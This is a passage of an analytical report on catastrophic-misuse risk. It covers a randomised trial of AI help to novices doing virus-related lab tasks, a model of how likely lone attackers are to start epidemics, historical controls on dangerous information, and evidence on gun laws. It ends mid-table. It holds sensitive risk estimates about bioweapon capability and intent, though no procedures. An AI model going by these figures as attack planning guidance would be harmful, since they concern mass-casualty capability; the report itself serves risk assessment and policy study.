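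*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

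Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five people without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences on the core tasks was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest sign that AI helped was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

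Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under their statistical model, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The probability that it helped is 85.5 per cent under the same model.

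The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' accounts fit the idea that beginners lacked something text could not give them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn technique by watching it. The models also made frequent mistakes on the task that needed the most specialised analysis, and a beginner may not know enough to spot them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

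The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

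Later models may do better for several reasons. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues point to newer tools, trained specifically on biological data, that make fewer of the errors that misled participants. People are also still learning to use AI. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although nobody yet knows how much that would have helped. Robots may also take over some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper that tests AI agents on tasks combining biology and programming, reports that leading models match or exceed experts, and that one model successfully directed a laboratory robot through a standard procedure. But Transformer notes that many kinds of laboratory work still involve too many steps to automate fully.

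The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could complete the whole project alone, with or without AI.

The trials with undergraduates provide even less evidence about how much AI would help trained people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the tacit knowledge and can tell good advice from bad, so AI might help them more than it helped the undergraduates. The METR post calls for trials with experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

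### Two attempts to restrict information

Institutions struggle even to measure these changes in time. The laboratory trial took four people working full-time for more than a year, according to METR, while AI companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Legislation usually takes even longer than the trial did. The United States has twice tried to stop dangerous information from spreading through the internet.

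After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill on bomb-making instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online that described bomb-making materials or processes. The version Congress passed in 1999 covers only people who knowingly aid a crime through their instructions.

The first draft of the rule would have covered many people who are not terrorists. Miners, demolition companies and chemistry students all have legitimate reasons to read about explosives, and American law strongly protects people who publish facts. The surviving version avoids both problems because it depends on what the person giving the instructions knows about their use. Prosecutors can use it against someone who coaches a bomber, but it does very little to slow the spread of instructions because it does not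 remove them from circulation.

The government began from a stronger position with encryption. For decades after the Second World War, serious work on codes needed machines that few people outside government could afford. Academic researchers published powerful new methods in the late 1970s. By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run them, so the price of a given level of encryption had collapsed.

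Officials argued that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe, the government put export controls on encryption software and proposed requiring "backdoors" that would let it read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption program to show that export-controlled code could be short enough to fit on a shirt.

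Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the export restrictions on encryption. Some lighter rules remain, but companies now sell products with strong encryption all over the world. The controls had become hard to enforce because encryption software was easy to copy, and keeping them would have hurt online shopping and banking, which depend on encryption. The spread of encryption also did more to protect people than to endanger them. There is less reason to be confident that the same would be true of a program that designs weapons or of files for home-made guns.

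Both attempts came after the information was public, and both targeted something with many lawful users. When an AI model is newly trained, only its developer has a copy, and the developer can limit who uses it. That gives the company a head start that officials did not have with bomb manuals or encryption. But a restricted release covers only that company's model, and the open-weight figures suggest that others catch up on general ability within months.

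### The bottleneck in nuclear weapons

Fissile material is the clearest case of institutions keeping up with a dangerous technology, since few states have acquired nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. Even so, control has required the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

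Fissile material is worth the effort of controlling for several reasons. Producing enough for a bomb takes large industrial plants that inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for. Few people have a lawful reason to buy it, so strict rules inconvenience almost nobody. As Toner points out, progress in nuclear technology has not steadily reduced the amount of uranium needed for a weapon, so controls based on that amount have stayed useful for decades.

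Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, but they are a bottleneck only at the frontier. Toner thinks export controls could limit how many developers can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. They can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to run an older model with a dangerous ability. Biology is harder to control than uranium but easier than software. Most laboratory equipment has many ordinary uses and is widely available, but some supplies come from specialised companies that can check their customers.

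### Where capabilities outrun institutions

Dangerous information and software generally spread faster than society can respond. According to published estimates, open-weight models may gain an ability that only the best closed models have within about three to nine months, while Congress took four years to pass even a narrow law on bomb-making instructions. This gap is most worrying in cybersecurity, where a copied program can carry out much of an attack by itself. But the measurements of that ability come from simulated networks without active defenders, and open-weight models did not yet have the largest recent gains when AISI tested them.

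The evidence supports the claim that many people can obtain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but not yet the claim that many can use it. Models that beat virologists on a written test gave beginners little measurable help in completing laboratory work. That finding dates from mid-2025 and could soon be out of date, because it depends on how clear the models' explanations are and how much of the work robots can do. No comparable trial has measured how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, who could do the most with better advice.

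So far, nuclear weapons have not become something many people can obtain. Whether that continues depends on whether the scarce ingredient stays scarce, and the same test can be applied to any other capability. Toner believes that AI able to help novices make known pathogens is close enough that the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, has already begun. The laboratory trial gives some reason to hope that this period will last longer than the written tests implied, because a beginner can download a model in an afternoon but still has to learn laboratory work.

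## How many people would use such a capability

The spread of skills and tools leads to an attack only if someone who wants to carry one out obtains them. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would choose mass destruction even if they would suffer for it themselves. He argues that because human character varies, some fraction of people would choose any given act, however cruel or self-defeating, but he does not estimate the size of the residual.

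### The argument from large numbers

Bostrom finds it plausible that, if anyone could destroy a city, a person picked at random would have a small chance of wanting to do it, out of hatred, nihilism, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. If *N* people have the capability and their average chance of using it in a given year is *p*, the expected number of attackers that year is *Np*. With 200 million holders and a *p* of one in 100 million, two people a year would be expected to attack. Bostrom thinks the idea would appeal to more people after a first attack, because everyone would then know that it could be done.

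By the law of large numbers, the number of attackers will be close to *Np* when *Np* is large, but *p* has to be estimated separately. It must also be the chance that someone who has the capability would attack, which may differ from the chance for people in general. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that people with more capability are no less motivated to attack. Specialists may be less motivated, because they have spent years in training and have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt mass murder in a given year. At that rate, 200,000 specialists would make one attempt every 50 years on average. If specialists were only a tenth as likely as other people to try, they would make one every 500 years.

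The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Luca Righetti, who wrote GovAI's report on bioterrorism, thinks people with doctorates in biology are more likely than others to attempt a biological attack, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a vetted scientist. When Righetti asked outside reviewers about this, four thought technical training made people less likely to radicalise, and two argued that it made them more likely to.

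Diffusion weakens any restraint that comes with expertise. As tools take over the skilled work, the people who hold the capability come to resemble the general public, and Bostrom's randomly chosen person represents them better. His list of motives fits some weapons better than others. For example, an extortionist can keep a bomb in a warehouse and bargain over it, but a contagious germ, once released, may kill him and his family.

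### Groups that sought mass-casualty weapons

Bostrom's two examples of willing groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both had money. According to inflation-adjusted figures in GovAI's report, Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and al-Qaeda took in about $30 million a year. Aum failed several times to produce biological agents before it turned to sarin.

Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people worldwide between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited in the same report. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five. The usual explanation for the low toll is that such weapons are hard to make, which also discourages people from trying. If that is right, attempts and deaths should both rise as the weapons get easier to make.

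Some evidence suggests a lack of interest instead. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease would also have killed people they considered their own. Covid-19 showed everyone what a pandemic could do, but it does not seem to have led either group to give biological weapons more thought.

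The record is good evidence that some organised groups want to kill thousands of people, but much weaker evidence that anyone wants to kill without limit. Toby Ord presents Aum as perhaps the best example of a group that sought to destroy humanity, and Thorstad replies that this is simply false. The disagreement matters because a group that expects to outlive its victims needs a weapon that will spare its own members. For Righetti's report, Rose Hadshar reviewed groups that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and judged which might have chosen a pandemic agent if they could have made one. She found one strong candidate, Aum, and six possible ones, and put the likely total at about 2.5 groups between 1970 and 2024.

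### People who would reject a smaller attack

Past attackers may also be the wrong people to study. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics worry about someone who sincerely believes the world would be better without humans, either for the sake of other species or to end suffering. Such a person has no reason to bomb a train, which would cause pain and bring the goal no closer. They would act only if they had a decent chance of killing nearly everyone. A technology that gave them this chance could therefore create new attackers as well as arm existing ones, and the number to expect could not be estimated from a count of past attacks.

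This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the five anthrax deaths that the danger is small. It is also hard to test, because people with such a motive would not attack until the right weapon existed, so there are no attacks to count. They can leave other evidence, such as what they write online. In an appendix to the GovAI report, Righetti compared the sizes of online communities and estimated that about 450,000 Americans, or 0.2 per cent of adults, hold beliefs that could justify causing an epidemic. He then used jihadist, far-right and environmental movements to estimate how often people with extreme views act on them, and assumed that between 10 and 50 per cent of the resulting attempts would involve a pandemic weapon.

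Righetti's median result was one attempt every ten years among all American adults. He estimated that 20 million people worldwide have a science or engineering degree and enough money, and for a population of that size the median was one attempt every 110 years, with a 90 per cent range from 6 to 1,900 years. The method is crude and may overestimate the rate, because much online misanthropy is posturing and a solitary pessimist may lack the comrades or propaganda that usually urge a jihadist on. But Righetti also left out people who act without any ideology, so the estimated rate could instead be too low.

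### Doubts about the size of the risk

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive and quotes two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history, which rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

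Airline pilots who have deliberately crashed passenger planes are evidence against Kelly's claim, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre could once have killed as many people. Sandberg's comparison is more useful because it explains why deadlier weapons have mostly stayed with states. As a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, it applies only to attackers who pay the full cost of a weapon, and thieves don't pay to develop what they steal. The link between cost and deaths is also weaker for contagious pathogens, because they multiply at no further expense to the attacker.

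Thorstad disputes Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. He objects that Ord shows only that biotechnology is spreading and that a few people have terrible motives. Thorstad says Ord would also need to show that the technology will let those people cause a catastrophe on that scale, and he finds almost no argument for it. He complains that Ord describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists, but not how far it fell short of its aims. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

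The Soviet example is weaker than it looks, because an army wants a weapon that works quickly and spares its own troops. An agent could fail on either count and still start a pandemic. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. One reader replied under his post that home biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence of that yet. This explains why direct evidence is missing, but it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 3,000. Thorstad had also argued that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would not include one existential catastrophe, and another reader objected that 10,000 natural pandemics should include much deadlier diseases.

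Thorstad's argument is about extinction and permanent collapse. Someone could accept all of it and still expect a lone attacker to start an epidemic that kills millions. Righetti tried to quantify that possibility.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti's model in the GovAI report covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 within three years. The model leaves out accidents, states and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

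He multiplies six parameters, *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*, to get the expected deaths per year. He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The table shows his central values for the case without new AI help.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
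| *L*: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| *O*: share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: rate of trying, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| *E*: chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *D*: average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The obstacles in *O* include suppliers' checks and the police. The report's summary table labels the *O* row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the section on the parameter shows the figures are success rates.

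Multiplying the first three rows gives about 19,500 capable PhDs, 52,000 capable graduates and 26,000 others. Multiplying each group's size by its yearly rate of attempts and adding the results gives a 0.77 per cent chance of an attack each year. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15 per cent. In Sotos's formula, this means nearly 100,000 holders, each with an average chance of about one in 13 million of making an attempt each year.

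Righetti also reports 0.15 per cent, or about one epidemic every 670 years. His other figures differ from this hand calculation because they are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew the parameters from a range of values. He reports 89,000 capable people and 2,000 expected deaths a year, while the hand calculation, which uses the central values, gives about 97,500 and 3,800.

How long people are willing to persevere affects the result through *L*. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles, so of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a full year. Novices who succeed today would mostly be the few who keep going for a year or more, so an AI model would have to speed up the work greatly to help the many who give up early.

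His main AI scenario has two conditions. First, in a three-month randomised trial, AI must raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, from about 1 to 11 per cent. Second, it must help graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found no such gain in laboratory success.

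| | Without new AI help | With the specified AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent credible intervals. If AI could also identify new viruses capable of causing a pandemic, Righetti's estimate would rise to 1.3 per cent and about 50,000 deaths a year.

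AI help also changes who poses the risk. Using the central values, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model. With AI help, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for about 60 per cent. Righetti also doubles the rate of trying for everyone without a PhD, because better odds might tempt more people. Without that doubling, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent on the central values. Most of the increase therefore comes from greater ability, but a sizeable part depends on a guess that more people would try.

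### Where the intent rates come from

How often people would try is the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti defines trying as at least a month of serious effort, and he starts from events that seem comparable. One database in the GovAI report lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Among about 20 million graduates over 30 years, that is roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year.

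He also uses plots to assassinate American presidents, because he guesses that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common. The report gives two conflicting rates for these plots. The main text gives 32 per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, since 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is about one per 430 million person-years.

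The rate Righetti chose for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the mistake may have pushed it up. The appendix's overall estimate is one per billion, 30 times lower. If the rates for all three groups were 30 times lower, the baseline chance of an epidemic would drop from 0.15 to 0.005 per cent a year.

A separate survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, would raise the estimate. The typical answer for biology PhDs was about one in 100,000 a year, more than 30 times Righetti's rate. Righetti treated the survey as an upper limit because some answers looked absurd, including two that implied one person in a thousand.

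The rates can also be compared with known attempts. If they apply to all 220 million people in the model, including those who would fail, two or three people a year spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon. That would be about 80 people in 30 years, compared with the 13 in the database, not all of whom wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the rates are too high. Righetti suspects that many attempts are missing from the records. The United States has had about eight public cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

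Because the model multiplies its parameters, the ones with the widest ranges add the most uncertainty. Righetti attributes his wide intervals mainly to the rate of intent among biology PhDs (0.03 to 3 per million) and the severity of an epidemic (100,000 to 10 million deaths). Severity affects only the death toll, so intent among PhDs is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimated chance of an epidemic.

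Expected deaths rise most when more people can make a virus and a larger share of them try. If 10 per cent of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only the rate of trying rose, to one per million, they would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the GovAI report in March and April 2025 and made their own estimates. Their pooled medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's on most results. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1 per cent without new AI help and 0.6 per cent with it. They put expected deaths at 2,000 without that help and 8,000 with it.

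The experts alone gave a higher baseline than Righetti, at 0.2 per cent and 5,000 deaths, but expected AI to add less, raising their estimates to 0.6 per cent and 7,000 deaths. Pooling the figures obscures this difference. One reviewer did not think AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought it might have a stronger effect than others believed. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap.

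The similar medians are weak confirmation of Righetti's estimates, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers before they answered. The larger survey is more independent, since its participants had not seen his estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from about 0.3 to 2 per cent in roughly comparable scenarios, but Righetti believes that those figures also include laboratory accidents.

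### Estimating an event with no precedent

Waiting to see whether an attack happens would be a slow way to test these estimates. If the true yearly chance of such an epidemic were 0.15 per cent, the chance of going 25 years without one would be 96 per cent. If it were 1.4 per cent, the top of Righetti's range, the chance would still be 70 per cent. Going 25 years without such an epidemic would therefore only slightly favour the lower figure. It would be strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10 per cent, because the chance of going that long without one would then be only 7 per cent.

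Righetti's model is better at comparing changes than at predicting a death toll. It suggests that making millions of graduates capable could raise the death toll more than modestly improving specialists' abilities, even if each graduate is less likely to try. This comparison would still hold if the estimates of intent were wrong by the same factor for every group, although the predicted total could then be off by a factor of 30 or more. The conclusion would be wrong if graduates were far less willing, relative to specialists, than Righetti assumes.

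His headline death tolls are medians, and a few very bad possibilities pull the average well above the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve, as quantities produced by multiplication often do, the baseline average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. The average is the right figure for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the expected loss.

Even the average leaves out the worst outcomes, because the range for an epidemic in Righetti's main scenarios ends at 10 million deaths. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is more than a billion. The model therefore cannot be used to settle the dispute between Ord and Thorstad. It also includes no separate estimate for people who would attack only if they could kill nearly everyone.

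More could be learned about intent. Police and intelligence agencies know of plots that never became public, and GovAI's report suggests that they may be able to narrow the range where outside researchers cannot. Even a rough count of people who had spent a month or more on such a project would help show whether the model's estimate of two or three a year is about right.

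## What firearms laws have and have not prevented

Governments have counted gun deaths for decades and changed gun laws many times, so researchers can compare what happened before and after each change.

Containment cannot mean the same thing for guns as for plutonium. Australia has strict gun laws, yet it had a record 4.1 million firearms in 2025, according to Reuters' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*. With that many in private hands, some will reach people who misuse them. A gun law works if it reduces deaths. Most disputes about gun laws are about how many people would have died without them, which nobody can observe.

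Governments use four main kinds of rule. Bans on types of weapon, such as semi-automatic rifles, mainly limit how many people one attacker can shoot, and leave people free to own other guns. Licensing makes people qualify before they own any gun, and lets the police withdraw permission later. Checks at sale look buyers up in official records, so they miss anyone without a record and anyone who buys outside the system. Buybacks and amnesties remove guns that people already own, though new purchases can replace them.

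### Australia's National Firearms Agreement

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within 12 days, the federal government and all eight states and territories approved the National Firearms Agreement, which combined all four kinds of rule. It banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns from general civilian ownership. Every owner needed a licence and a genuine reason to have a gun, and self-defence did not count. The states had to register every gun and refuse a licence to anyone who had committed a violent crime in the previous five years. Buyers had to wait 28 days and go through a licensed dealer, and owners had to lock their guns away.

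Australia's federal government bought 643,726 newly banned guns at market value and paid for them with a levy on income tax. Owners also gave up tens of thousands of legal guns without payment, bringing the total above 700,000 in a country of about 12 million adults. Medical Xpress' *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) reports that more than a million were destroyed, perhaps a third of all privately owned guns. Many people who handed in a banned gun kept a legal one, so the number of armed households probably fell by much less than the number of guns.

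In the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five people died, not counting the gunman. They killed 104 people, according to The Conversation's *No massacres and an accelerating decline in overall gun deaths*. The next such shooting was 22 years later, in May 2018, when a licensed gun owner killed six members of his family at Osmington in Western Australia. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach. The rate fell from about seven such shootings a decade to fewer than one.

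*Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, by the public health researcher Simon Chapman and his colleagues, compares all gun deaths before and after the agreement. The table gives the main results.

| | 1979–1996 | 1997–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun deaths per 100,000 people a year | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Average yearly change in that rate | −3.0% | −4.9% |
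| Suicides and homicides by other means per 100,000 people a year | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Average yearly change in that rate | +2.1% | −1.4% |

Gun deaths were already falling before 1996 and fell faster afterwards. But the trend in deaths by other means changed even more, from rising to falling. A gun law would not obviously reduce hangings, so something else may have been reducing all these deaths. Chapman and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not tell whether the law had caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

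### How much the law caused

Chapman was much more confident about mass shootings. Samara McPhedran, an Australian researcher, had argued that mass shootings are rare and that the long gap after 1996 might be a return to normal after an unusually bad decade. In a 2018 paper that Medical Xpress describes, Chapman and colleagues estimated that if the underlying rate had not changed, the odds of a 22-year gap would be one in 200,000.

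A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If 13 shootings fell at random across 40 years, the chance that all of them would fall in the first 18 is (18/40)^13, or about one in 32,000, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But this calculation assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't test McPhedran's argument that the rate had been unusually high for a while.

Eleven of the 13 shootings happened in the decade from 1987, and only two in the eight years before it. Another two happened between May 1996 and the end of 2025. If the underlying rate was the same before 1987 as after May 1996, at least two of these four shootings would fall in the earlier eight years about one time in five. Australia therefore clearly became safer than it had been between 1987 and 1996, but there were too few shootings to show that it became safer than it had been before 1987.

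New Zealand's experience provides evidence both for and against a ban. The country had several mass shootings between 1990 and early 1997. It kept many semi-automatic rifles legal but had no shooting of comparable size for the next 22 years. This suggests that a cluster of mass shootings can end without a ban, although New Zealand has only about a fifth of Australia's population and so would probably have fewer attacks anyway. But in 2019, a man with an ordinary gun licence killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, using semi-automatic rifles of a kind that Australia had banned.

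Researchers disagree even more about overall gun deaths, partly because they use different methods to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, compared deaths after the agreement with a projection of earlier trends. Only gun suicide was significantly lower than projected. Both researchers had declared ties to gun-owners' groups, and critics complained that they had left out mass shootings, which the agreement was mainly meant to prevent. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* searched the same data for sudden breaks in the trend, without assuming when one would occur, and found no large effect.

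A study summarised in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* found almost the opposite of Baker and McPhedran's result. It compared Australia with a weighted average of 28 other countries to estimate what would have happened without the buyback. Homicide fell significantly relative to that average, but suicide did not.

In *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), Gilmour and colleagues found that the agreement had no measurable extra effect on gun suicide among women, and that among men the trend moved upwards afterwards. They thought more detailed legal changes in 1991 had probably done more to reduce gun suicide and homicide, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. If they are right, gun laws did save lives in Australia, but the national agreement gets too much of the credit. Some states had also tightened their laws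 after earlier massacres. Victoria, for example, extended registration from handguns to rifles and shotguns, according to *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020).

In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the evidence and judged it strongest for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, though they noted that these had been declining before 1996. That seems fair, and the agreement probably prevented some mass shootings, but the data cannot show how many.

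Removing guns did not permanently reduce the number in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in 2026 that the country had more guns than at the time of Port Arthur, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme*. The population has grown by about half since then, so the number per person may still be lower, and the ban has kept most semi-automatic rifles from being added. The national buyback that followed the Bondi attack has started slowly, and only two of the eight states and territories have joined. New South Wales, which has more than 1.1 million guns, took in 1,949 in the first month, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026).

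### What American research has established

The United States has more gun laws to compare, because each state makes its own. RAND has reviewed studies of these laws since 2016 in *The Science of Gun Policy*. The fifth and last planned edition, published in January (RAND 2026), covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition.

RAND grades the evidence for each effect of each law. "Limited" evidence means that at least one sound study found a significant effect, even if others found nothing clear. "Moderate" evidence requires two or more studies that found significant effects in the same direction, and no equally good study that contradicts them. "Supportive", the highest grade, requires at least three studies that found effects in the same direction, using at least two independent datasets between them. The grades measure confidence, so a law with supportive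 evidence may still have a small effect.

*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports the new ratings. There is supportive evidence that laws making owners store guns out of children's reach reduce suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people, and that higher minimum ages for buying a gun reduce gun suicides among the young. There is also supportive evidence that homicides rise under "stand-your-ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in public, and under laws that require officials to issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria.

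There is moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. There is also moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides, and that banning gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders reduces killings of partners. The evidence for these bans is stronger where the law also makes people hand over the guns they own. There is limited evidence that permit-to-purchase laws, a form of licensing, reduce homicides, though RAND says its confidence in these laws has grown.

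The evidence on mass shootings is much thinner. Only a few policies have even limited evidence of an effect, among them permit-to-purchase laws and bans on high-capacity magazines, which let a gunman fire many rounds before reloading. RAND calls the evidence inconclusive for bans on assault weapons (a legal category that mostly means military-style semi-automatic rifles), in a passage quoted by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA, 2026). An earlier edition of RAND's review had already rated the evidence for magazine bans "limited", according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

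A law with an inconclusive rating may still work. The United States accounts for 16 to 26 per cent of the world's public mass shootings (Peterson and Densley, 2026, *Trends and Recommendations*), but mass shootings make up only about 0.2 per cent of American murders (Scholars Strategy Network). RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that real effects are hard to detect with only 50 states to compare, and even harder when the outcome is rare.

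Suppose a state averages one mass shooting every four years and passes a law that halves the rate. The chance of going ten years without a shooting would rise from 8 to 29 per cent. Even with this very effective law, the state would probably have at least one shooting in the decade, and a similar state without the law might have none.

States also tend to combine gun laws. By CBS News's count, 11 states and Washington, D.C., banned assault weapons, and all of them also banned high-capacity magazines. Only a few states banned the magazines alone, so researchers can hardly separate the effects of the two bans. The federal ban of 1994 to 2004 also covered both. The campaign group Everytown cites an estimate by Lundberg and colleagues that keeping that ban in force would have prevented 38 public mass shootings from 2005 to 2022. But a 2021 Rockefeller Institute brief found that permit requirements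 were associated with fewer mass public shootings and magazine bans with fewer victims, while assault-weapon bans did not appear to affect how often the shootings happened.

### Japan

Hardly anyone in Japan has a gun. The law prohibits gun ownership with some exceptions, and ordinary civilians cannot own handguns. Someone who wants a shotgun for hunting or sport has to attend a class, pass written and shooting tests and provide a medical certificate. The police interview applicants, check their backgrounds and inspect where they will keep the gun. Applicants for a rifle must normally have owned a shotgun for ten years. In March 2025 Japan extended that rule to some partly rifled shotguns, after a licensed owner in Nagano killed four people with a hunting gun and a knife.

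Japanese civilians own roughly 0.3 guns per 100 people, compared with about 120 in the United States. In most recent years, shootings have killed fewer than ten people in Japan, which has a population of more than 120 million. Japan's gun laws have not prevented every shooting. Licensed owners occasionally kill people, and the man who assassinated former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 made his own gun.

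The law explains only part of this. The American rate of homicides committed without guns is more than one per 100,000 people a year, several times Japan's rate for all homicides, so Japan would probably have few murders even with looser gun laws. Japan also had no large stock of civilian guns to remove when it passed its main gun law in 1958. A country with hundreds of millions of guns could pass the same law and still have the guns. Japan's suicide rate is higher than the American rate, although very few of its suicides involve a gun.

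### Whether people kill by other means

If people who cannot get a gun kill just as many with something else, a gun law changes only the weapon. The table lists attacks by single individuals in several countries, including some of the deadliest with each weapon. The figures therefore show what is possible and are a poor guide to the average attack.

| Means | Attack | People killed |
|---|---|---|
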